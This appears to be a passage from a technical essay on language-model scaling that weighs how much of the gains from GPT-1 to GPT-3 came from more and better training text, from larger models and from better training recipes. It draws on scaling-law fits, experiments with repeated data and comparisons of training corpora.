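In the main fit, D is the size of the training corpus, regardless of how many times the model read it. GPT-2's D is about 10 billion tokens whether it made 10 passes or 40. This is the right quantity for estimating the effect of distinct text, but any benefit of repetition then shows up in other terms in the formula.

Ho and colleagues tried two alternative ways to count training tokens. One counts every token processed, and the other gives repeated tokens diminishing value, based on experiments with repeated text. Many papers don't report the number of passes over the data, so they either dropped those models (around 100) or assumed a single pass.

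| What D counts | Median halving time, preprint | Median halving time, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Tokens processed, unknowns dropped | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Tokens processed, one pass assumed | 9.1 months | 1.7 months |
| Diminishing value, unknowns dropped | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Diminishing value, one pass assumed | 9.2 months | 5.8 months |

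The NeurIPS estimate of 1.7 months has an interval that extends below zero, so under that definition the fit shows no significant progress in methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the definition because repeated passes clearly bring diminishing returns, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes. Assuming a single pass for the other papers adds to the problem, because a model that actually made 50 passes is recorded with a fiftieth of its tokens.

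The exponents also change when D counts every token processed and models with an unknown number of passes are left out. The size exponent α roughly doubles from 0.083 to 0.168, and β falls from 0.030 to 0.018. Model size would then account for considerably more of the gains, and text for less. With diminishing value for repeats, the exponents are 0.090 and 0.026, close to the main fit. So the published shares probably hold when repeats are treated sensibly, as having diminishing value, but not when every repeat counts in full. The early GPT models are hard for either method to handle, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 reused their text many times and GPT-3 hardly did.

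### Better text, or better use of text

A model can need less text because a better training recipe lets it learn more from each token, or because the text itself is better. Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot separate these effects, so the 5.0% and 7.4% that they attribute to data efficiency could come from better recipes, better text or both.

Under their law, text accounts for between 29.7% and 37.1% of the gain from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The lower figure counts only the greater amount of text, and the higher one also assumes that all the data efficiency came from better text. The range is narrow only because the date explains little over so short a period. Text could also have improved unevenly from year to year, and a jump in quality at one laboratory would mostly end up in the prediction error.

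Two of the three test collections consist of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, while keeping the total amount of text fixed, cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a fall of 0.39 nats. By their main estimate, better methods lower perplexity each year by around 10%, or 0.105 nats, so the change of text was equivalent to nearly four years of measured progress.

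Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2, whose corpus left out Wikipedia, scores worse on WikiText than it otherwise would. Some of GPT-3's advantage on such a test comes from training on Wikipedia, which a formula with only N, D and the date cannot represent.

Other changes in practice also make the trend harder to measure. Splitting text into subwords lowered perplexity by about 30% in an older, otherwise unchanged LSTM, so this change may make progress around the time of GPT-1 look larger than it was. OpenAI also doubled the context length from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and again from GPT-2 to GPT-3. According to a rough calculation in the paper, longer contexts may have reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as better methods did.

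### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues' scaling law assumes that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying the training text by a fixed factor, whatever the model's size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training models with and without well-known improvements. They were examining Ho and colleagues' estimate that compute efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

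In one study, researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, including the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model encodes word order, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements over an LSTM cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7. Because improvements overlap, multiplying results from separate papers will overstate progress.

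Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The gap widens as models get larger because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the gap reaches 352-fold, assuming developers divide compute between model size and text by Kaplan's rule. They multiply this by 3.7 for the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's and by 2.6 for all the improvements that don't depend on scale, which gives a total of about 3,360.

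The switch from LSTMs can't explain any difference among the GPT models, which are all transformers. A second comparison, between a modern transformer and one with four components put back to an early style, is more relevant to them. The two had nearly identical exponents, so improvements of this kind probably gave GPT-3 a roughly constant multiple of compute. If OpenAI's changes after GPT-2 had doubled efficiency, which is a generous assumption, better methods would account for 10–13% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, because compute rose between 90-fold and 360-fold over the same step. That agrees with the small efficiency shares in Ho and colleagues' transformer rows.

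If a method helps more at larger scale, its benefit grows along with compute budgets, and a formula with a fixed yearly rate attributes that growth to the passage of time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. They give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

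### The missing factor of 6.5

Gundlach and colleagues can't account for a factor of about 6.5, the ratio of 22,000 to 3,360. They suggest it could come from better selection of training text, better tokenizers, many small innovations they didn't test, or an error in their extrapolated exponents. They ran no experiments that changed the corpus. They took estimates from other papers of at most 3-fold for better data and 1.68-fold for tokenizers, but left both out of the total as too uncertain. Together, the two would give up to about 5-fold, which would nearly close the gap.

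Even if better text explained the entire remaining factor of 6.5, that would be under a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The gap may also not exist. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that Ho and colleagues' method is biased because measured efficiency is correlated with compute, and that correcting for this may cut the estimate about tenfold. A tenfold cut would leave a gain of 2,200, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues had already explained. Because both estimates are so uncertain, the gap between them is poor evidence for or against the importance of text.

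### Regressions on total compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all after GPT-3. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, instead of the loss. Their regression is:

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

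The period effect is the same for every developer and represents shared progress in methods, while the developer effect represents each company's lasting advantage. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and shared progress over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best-scoring model at the start of the period and 88% for the best-scoring model at the end.

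Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Their regression uses only the logarithm of that product, with a single coefficient β, so ten times more text counts for as much as ten times more parameters. The 88% share therefore covers both combined. The paper counts the quality of the text separately, listing high-quality datasets as part of the developer effect along with fine-tuning and engineering skill.

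Ho and colleagues tried a law based only on total compute and rejected it. Under such a law, a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would do as well as a model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. The law also fit worse in the range that laboratories use, with an error of about 0.055, against 0.047 for the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens.

The percentages also depend on which models are in the sample, a problem Lewontin described in studies of heredity. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 45% among the 122 models from major developers. The regression left about 47% of the variation across the full sample unexplained. None of these percentages measures a factor's share of any particular improvement.

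A regression with separate coefficients for parameters and tokens would test whether the two count equally. The data exist, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from those two quantities. But larger models are generally trained on more text, so the two coefficients might be as hard to separate as Ho and colleagues' two yearly rates were.

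## Experiments that vary how much text a model reads

Researchers can train copies of one model on different amounts of text and compare the results, whereas regressions on published models estimate the effect of text from models that also differ in other ways.

### One model on pieces of WebText2

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 (the number of values that represent each token inside the network) on fixed subsets of WebText2. The model had the same shape as the second-largest GPT-2, with about 708 million parameters excluding embeddings. The subsets ranged from about 22 million tokens to nearly the whole corpus of 23 billion. Each run continued until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

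The formula that they fitted to these runs and similar ones at other sizes gives the cost of limited text for this model.

| Distinct tokens | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.49 |
| 1 billion | 2.81 |
| 10 billion | 2.46 |
| 22 billion | 2.42 |
| Unlimited | 2.38 |

Increasing the text from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.34 nats, but going from 10 billion to unlimited text lowers it by only 0.08. A model of this size could therefore get most of the benefit of more text from a corpus the size of WebText. The table leaves out the smallest subset because the formula fits it badly. At 22 million tokens, one epoch takes only about 40 parameter updates, and overfitting sets in very early.

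Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. They ignored increases in loss of less than about 0.02 nats from limited text, because the loss varies by that much between runs that differ only in their random seed. By this standard, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 distinct tokens. For a billion parameters, that is 23 billion tokens, close to the size of WebText2, which is why models under a billion parameters hardly overfit it.

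By the same rule, WebText had enough text for a model of about 300 million parameters, and GPT-1's books had enough for one of about 19 million. GPT-1 was therefore already short of text. Training a model with 175 billion parameters until its loss stopped improving would take about a trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

Applying the rule to GPT-3 is a long extrapolation, but it is more reasonable than it sounds because, under the rule, overfitting depends only on the ratio of N^0.74 to the number of tokens. A 175-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens has the same ratio as the 708-million-parameter model trained on about 170 million tokens, which is well within the tested range. For both, the formula predicts a loss 39% above the level with unlimited text. The extrapolation is doubtful mainly because it assumes that the same ratio still governs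 overfitting in a model more than a hundred times larger.

### Equal training on less text

In Kaplan and colleagues' design, a model given less text can also stop training sooner and so use less compute. Google's T5 experiments kept the amount of training fixed. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained a model of about 220 million parameters several times, each time on 34 billion tokens drawn from a smaller part of the C4 web corpus.

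The model scored 83.3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, when trained on the full corpus. It scored 82.9 with 64 passes over 537 million tokens, 79.6 with 1,024 passes over 34 million, and 76.3 with 4,096 passes over 8 million, the smallest slice. Training loss fell as the slices shrank, so Raffel and colleagues suspected that the model was memorising them.

The 64-pass result, in which repeating text appeared to do almost no harm, is a poor guide to GPT-3. T5 learns by restoring passages that the researchers cut out of the text, so the missing passages can differ each time a page repeats. The scores also come after further training on each task, which may hide a difference in loss.

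Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-style models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained models with 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on subsets of C4, keeping the number of tokens processed fixed for each model size. The larger subsets contained the smaller ones, so the kind of text stayed as similar as possible. The table shows the 2.8-billion-parameter models, each of which processed 55 billion tokens. The score is an average over 19 tasks, scaled so that random guessing is 0 and the maximum is 100.

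| Distinct tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | 1 | 20.9 |
| 28 billion | 2 | 20.4 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 20.6 |
| 9 billion | 7 | 19.7 |
| 4 billion | 14 | 19.2 |
| 1.25 billion | 44 | 14.1 |

For up to four passes over the same text, the differences from training on new text were about as large as the variation between runs with different random seeds. Loss showed the same pattern. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that further passes gave worthwhile gains up to about 16, after which the gains shrank very quickly.

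GPT-3 read WebText2 and Wikipedia about three times each during training, and these results suggest that the repetition did little harm to its performance.

### A formula for the value of repeats

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repeats gives a geometric series, which they approximated as:

D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

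Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.4, which makes each repeat worth about 94% of the previous one. Four passes over a text are then as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. That multiple is 10.6 for 16 passes and 14.1 for 30, and it cannot exceed 16.4.

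"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" discounts extra parameters in the same way as repeated text. For a given amount of text, the model size that makes the best use of compute in one pass is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Parameters beyond that size lose value faster than repeated text does, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. Under this formula, no model can do better than one 6.3 times the best size. The paper then puts the adjusted token and parameter counts into a Chinchilla-type law fitted to C4.

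This version explains 78% of the variation in the runs. A simpler version, in which only repeated text loses value, explains 74%, but its R\* is just 2.9. The two versions fit almost equally well but differ on whether repeated text or surplus parameters cause the shortfall. The difference matters for GPT-3, which would have had a huge surplus of parameters if trained on GPT-2's text.

### When repetition does harm

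Too many passes over the same text make a model worse on new text, but the formula allows the loss only to level off, not to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most runs where this happened before fitting the formula, arguing that a developer would stop training in time.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues kept those runs in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They trained hundreds of models, with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. At high repetition, Muennighoff's formula predicted a loss that was too low, and the error was larger for larger models. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U. Repeats still help, but each one also causes some overfitting, and causes more when the model is large relative to the amount of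 distinct text.

The penalty means that a given amount of compute is better used on a larger model and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model with 2.2 billion parameters made three passes and reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a model with 950 million parameters, the size given by Muennighoff's law, made seven passes and reached 19.3.

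In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass over the same text is worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The effect of further passes depends heavily on the number of distinct tokens per parameter. They trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The table shows the change in each model's loss, in bits per byte, relative to a single pass. At 4.2 bytes per token, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.29 nats per token.

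| Parameters | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | −0.031 | −0.051 | −0.062 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 1 billion | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The larger models gained more from a second pass through the text but overfitted sooner. The best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed near four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. That explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models overfit sooner on repeated text, since some kept the amount of text fixed and others increased it with model size.

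*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a 2025 theoretical paper, also reports small language-model runs consistent with the claim in its title.

The best number of passes also depends heavily on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used neither dropout nor weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling the parameters toward zero. Across their five larger models, the best number of passes was about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, where U is the number of tokens in the text and N is the number of parameters. For a model of 146 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the rule gives about 4 passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues found the best result at 59. For GPT-2 on WebText, it gives about 12. GPT-2 probably made between 10 and 40 passes, and its held-out loss was still improving, so either it made close to 10 or repetition did less harm under OpenAI's recipe.

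Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cuts their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking parts of the input, on top of strong weight decay, improves models as much as 1.3 times more distinct text would. Both results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, so a 2020 version of GPT-3 limited to old text wouldn't have had these protections.

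### Gopher against Chinchilla

The best-known large experiment with more text also changed the model's size. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the same compute would have produced a better model if they had trained one a quarter of the size on four times as many tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, estimated as parameters times tokens.

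Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. On LAMBADA it scored 77.4%, against 74.5% for Gopher and 76.2% for GPT-3. It also did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of other tests.

The Chinchilla result shows only that Gopher had too many parameters and too little text for its compute, though people often cite it as proof that text matters more than size. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which freed compute for the extra tokens. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, the smaller size raised the loss by 0.031 nats and the extra tokens lowered it by 0.057, for a net improvement of just 0.026. A lab that had started with a 10-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens would have lowered its loss by training a larger model on fewer tokens.

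This is the only comparison here with models as large as GPT-3, so we can apply it to GPT-3 without extrapolating in size. It supports the earlier estimate that GPT-3 was too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. But neither DeepMind model was trained on a small corpus many times over, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done if trained on GPT-2's text.

### GPT-3 without the new text

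OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. If only 10 billion distinct tokens of the kind it used for GPT-2 had been available, the model would have read each page about 30 times.

Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 30 passes over 10 billion tokens are equivalent to one pass over about 140 billion. Training on 140 billion tokens instead of 300 billion raises the loss by only 0.04 nats. The formula also discounts parameters beyond the 510 million it treats as right for 10 billion tokens, so the 175-billion-parameter model is predicted to perform no better than one with 3.2 billion. This raises the loss by another 0.16 nats, for a total increase of 0.20.

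The same formula gives the loss for all four combinations of model and text. Each run processes 300 billion tokens, which is in the middle of the plausible range for GPT-2.

| | 10 billion distinct tokens, 30 passes | 300 billion distinct tokens, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.36 | 2.30 |
| 175 billion parameters | 2.27 | 2.08 |

The gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is 0.28 nats. New text accounts for 19% of it if added before the model is enlarged and 70% if added afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which is based on a different corpus and smaller models, gave 17% and 72%. The agreement is encouraging, but both formulas rest on the assumption that a model far too large for its text gains little from its extra parameters. They also disagree about the size of this penalty, which is 0.51 nats in Kaplan's formula.

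Under the simpler version of Muennighoff's formula, in which only repeated text loses value, the penalty is 0.14 nats, and new text accounts for 36% of the gain whichever factor is counted first. The largest model in the experiments behind either version had 8.7 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

A larger problem is that, with 10 billion distinct tokens, GPT-3 would have had only 0.06 per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues tested similar ratios at a smaller scale by training models for a single pass on 100 million tokens. Models with over 2 billion parameters, or at most 0.05 tokens per parameter, did significantly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. If the same proportions held for 10 billion tokens, a model with 20 to 100 billion parameters would have beaten the 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers expected better regularisation to keep larger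 models from doing worse, but did not show that it does.

Chai and Xiong's results are more pessimistic. Their penalty for repetition is 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is R × N/U, as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. Chai and Xiong's most extreme runs had a z of about 100, but z is about 508 for GPT-3 on 10 billion tokens, which makes the penalty 16 bits per byte. The formula plainly fails at that scale, because guessing every byte at random gives a loss of only 8 bits per byte. Their rule for the best number of passes gives about one.

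OpenAI trained for more than one pass over the text, which suggests that one pass was not best. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, stopping after one pass would have raised the loss by 0.33 nats. This is probably an underestimate because there was so little text per parameter.

The closest real case to training GPT-3 on GPT-2's text is Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that Meta trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text. Its held-out loss fell throughout training except for a small rise at the start of the fifth pass, when Meta stopped. So a model near GPT-3's size can benefit from several passes over the same text. But Galactica had 15 times as many distinct tokens per parameter as GPT-3 would have had on GPT-2's text, and Meta didn't train a comparison model on fresh text.

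A penalty between 0.14 and 0.5 nats is therefore plausible, but the lower end requires that OpenAI could have controlled overfitting. Under the two formulas that discount surplus parameters, a GPT-3 trained only on the old text would still beat GPT-2 but would keep less than a third of the gain.

### GPT-2 on GPT-1's books

Training GPT-2 on GPT-1's corpus would have caused a milder version of the same problem. The books held about 1.2 billion tokens, so processing 300 billion tokens would have taken 250 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.71 nats, 0.35 higher than the 2.36 for GPT-2 on WebText.

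According to the formula, a model of GPT-1's size would have had a loss of 2.97 on the same books. Enlarging it to GPT-2's size would have lowered the loss by 0.26 nats, and then switching to the larger corpus would have lowered it by another 0.35. Text accounts for 57% of the gain if the model is enlarged first, but only about 30% if the corpus is. These figures assume that the books and the web pages were the same kind of text, which they were not.

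This estimate needs much less extrapolation than the one for GPT-3. GPT-2 trained on the books would have 0.8 distinct tokens per parameter, which falls between Chai and Xiong's 1-billion and 2-billion-parameter models trained on a billion tokens. Both of those models did best after about four passes and were worse after 16 than after one, so without strong regularisation OpenAI would have had to stop long before 250. Chai and Xiong also trained their 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion distinct tokens. Its best measured loss was 0.089 bits per byte (about 0.26 nats per token) lower than with 1 billion, and was still falling when training ended. WebText was eight times larger than GPT-1's books, so a penalty of around 0.35 nats is believable.

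## Experiments that vary which text a model reads

GPT-3 was trained on more text than GPT-2, and on different kinds of text. The scaling laws measure training text only by its number of tokens, so they predict the same loss for 10 billion tokens of textbooks as for 10 billion tokens of product listings.

One could give each corpus a quality multiplier, so that 10 billion tokens from a good corpus count as 20 billion ordinary ones. In the refitted Chinchilla law, this doubling would shrink the token term by about 22%. But the token term disappears as text becomes unlimited, so the law would still predict that unlimited product listings and unlimited textbooks produce equally good models. Yet a small model can learn only some of the patterns in its text, so the kind of text matters even when there is plenty of it.

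The alternative is to swap the corpus, keep the recipe and compute fixed, and test the resulting models.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that crosses training recipes with corpora. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose builders used a trained classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

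They trained combinations of the two at five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and varied the model size at each budget to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They compared the models' scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever corpus most resembled that text.

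At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest corpus had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a gain of 3.7.

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. The sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. With only one run per combination, the experiment cannot separate interaction from noise in the other 12%.

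Their compute figures show more overlap between the gains from recipe and corpus than that conclusion suggests. If the gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. But changing both the recipe and the corpus raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The share of the gain credited to each therefore depends on which is changed first.

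| | Text changed first | Recipe changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from newer text | 12.0× | about 4× |
| Gain from newer recipe | about 1.2× | 3.7× |
| Both | about 15× | about 15× |
| Text's share, on a logarithmic scale | 92% | 52% |

The score gains from better text and a better recipe can add up even though their compute savings overlap, if scores rise fastest at small compute budgets. Better text lets a model reach the old score with a twelfth of the compute, and at that smaller budget the extra points from a better recipe replace less compute than they would at a larger one. Whichever change is counted first, the newer text accounts for at least half the gain.

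### Newer text that did worse

The gains were not steady over time. The Pile, a public corpus released within a year of GPT-3, did much worse in the experiment than OpenWebText. Its builders put variety ahead of filtering and combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates. The researchers suggest that much of this text does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it holds far more text. They also had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's compute multiplier, which adds to the error.

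The original test of the corpus, in *The Pile* (2021), had a more favourable result. The experiment, which Ho and colleagues cite, used a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 to compare three corpora, each cut to about 40 GB, the size of WebText.

| Training text | Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% |
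| CC-100, cleaned English pages from Common Crawl | 1.329 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.128 | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% |

Training on the Pile gives much better results on the Pile itself and on Wikipedia articles, which it contains. On LAMBADA, training on cleaned Common Crawl gives slightly better perplexity but slightly worse accuracy than training on the Pile. Raw Common Crawl gives better results on the Pile than the cleaned version does, perhaps because cleaning removes code and other unusual text that the Pile includes. Which corpus is best therefore depends on the test.

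### Corpora under a fixed recipe

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran a more systematic version of this test. They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales and compared corpora by CORE, the average score on 22 tasks, adjusted so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, models trained on four public corpora scored as follows.

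| Corpus | CORE score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |

RefinedWeb ranked first even though all of its text comes from Common Crawl, while Dolma and RedPajama also include curated sources such as Wikipedia. In this comparison, careful cleaning of web pages helped more than adding curated sources.

Even the choice of software for extracting text from web pages affects the score. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on text that Common Crawl had already extracted. When Li and colleagues extracted the text themselves with better software, the score rose to 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the program. They point out that C4, RedPajama and Dolma all use Common Crawl's weaker extraction.

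Choosing pages with a trained classifier raised the score further, from 27.5 to 30.2 at the same scale. Among models with 7 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier.

A large stock of raw text can help even a small model, because whoever trains it can be more selective. At every scale, DataComp-LM lets participants choose from a pool about 57 times as large as the amount of text they train on. OpenAI similarly kept only about one part in 79 of its Common Crawl text for GPT-3. Some of what looks like an improvement in text quality may therefore result from collecting more text.

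### Runs too small to run out of text

The 2026 experiment tests the effect of which text a model reads, but it can't test the effect of how much text is available, because its runs read fewer tokens than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations has about 290 million parameters and reads about 5.8 billion tokens. The 49 combinations used a smaller budget, at which a run reads about 3.2 billion.

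Even the models trained on the oldest corpus would not have finished a single pass through it, so its small size did not raise their loss. The Kaplan formula predicts that it would raise the loss of a model of GPT-3's size by 0.51 nats. The 12-fold gain is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that a bigger supply of text drove the early GPT improvements.

The experiment also used much less compute than the GPT models. Training GPT-1 took about eight times as many operations as the largest run in the experiment, and training GPT-3 took about 31,000 times as many.

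The researchers give two reasons why the balance between text and recipes might shift at larger scale. First, junk text harms a small model more because the model has little spare capacity, while a large model may be able to absorb it. Second, many recipe improvements were valuable mainly because they kept training stable or saved memory, which made larger runs possible. That benefit doesn't appear as an efficiency gain in a small run.

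The ranking of corpora seems to hold as training runs grow. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing text at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and again at 5.7 × 10²¹, and the scores at the two scales had a correlation of 0.885. The gaps between the corpora could still narrow, since a correlation doesn't measure their size.

Larger runs give some idea of the gaps between corpora. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the 2026 experiment. According to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), the model trained on Nvidia's own corpus, Nemotron-CC, scored 3 and 7 points higher on an average of benchmarks than models trained on two other recent corpora.

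Allen-Zhu then used Nemotron-CC to test Canon layers, an architectural change that lets each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. The change added 0.8 points at the same scale. Allen-Zhu's ordinary models scored 57.7 with 1.3 billion parameters and 66.9 with 8 billion, so 3 to 7 points is about the gain from two to four times as many parameters, if Nvidia's average behaves the same way. Text still mattered a lot at that scale. But this compares one architectural change with a choice among corpora, so it can't show the relative value of all recipe improvements since 2019.

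Allen-Zhu's results also support the worry that progress in recipes is hard to see in small runs. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, differences between carefully tuned architectures almost vanished. With a trillion tokens or more, Canon layers helped in every matched comparison. Even the smaller setting is 78 times as large as the top budget in the 2026 experiment, so that experiment's 3.7-fold gain from recipes may be an underestimate for larger models.

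### Tuning and the choice of test

Recipes are harder to compare fairly than corpora because each has settings that need tuning. The researchers searched for a good learning rate at five combinations of model size and training length, and used a fitted formula for the rest. For OLMo-2 they used the settings Ai2 published for small models. They think the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars. Training with their version of the GPT-3 recipe was also unstable on the Pile.

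Tuning can affect scores as much as the changes under study. Allen-Zhu's standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's baseline with the same text and budget, a difference nearly as large as the gap between Nemotron-CC and its closest rival.

The ranking of recipes also depends on the test. At the largest budget, NeoX, a 2020s recipe, scored below GPT-2's recipe on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages. The researchers warn that quite different text would probably do best on tests of coding or problem-solving.

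OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for judging progress by perplexity on held-out text, which has stayed informative while successive tests became too easy. On OpenAI's main evaluation text, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and its later models are below 0.8. The measure works well for a series of models from one laboratory but less well for comparing corpora, because a test can strongly favour the corpus it came from. On the Pile's own text, a model trained on the Pile scored 0.943, against 1.329 for one trained on a different corpus.

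### GPT-2 for $48

Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small open program for training language models, with a public leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2's CORE score on a machine with eight graphics processors. OpenAI's GPT-2 training run took 168 hours on 2019 hardware and cost about $43,000. In October 2025, Willison (2025) reported that nanochat needed about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2. By March 2026 the record was 2.02 hours, at a cost of about $48.

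In March 2026, switching to an Nvidia corpus called ClimbMix cut the leaderboard's record training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The reduction slightly overstates the benefit of the new corpus, because the older run beat GPT-2's score by a wider margin. Both corpora are also modern, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either improves on WebText.

Karpathy puts the run at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-2 probably took 10 to 40 petaflop/s-days, so matching its score now takes about 20 to 90 times less arithmetic. The reduction comes from both better recipes and better text, and the leaderboard has no run that uses the modern recipe on GPT-2's kind of text.

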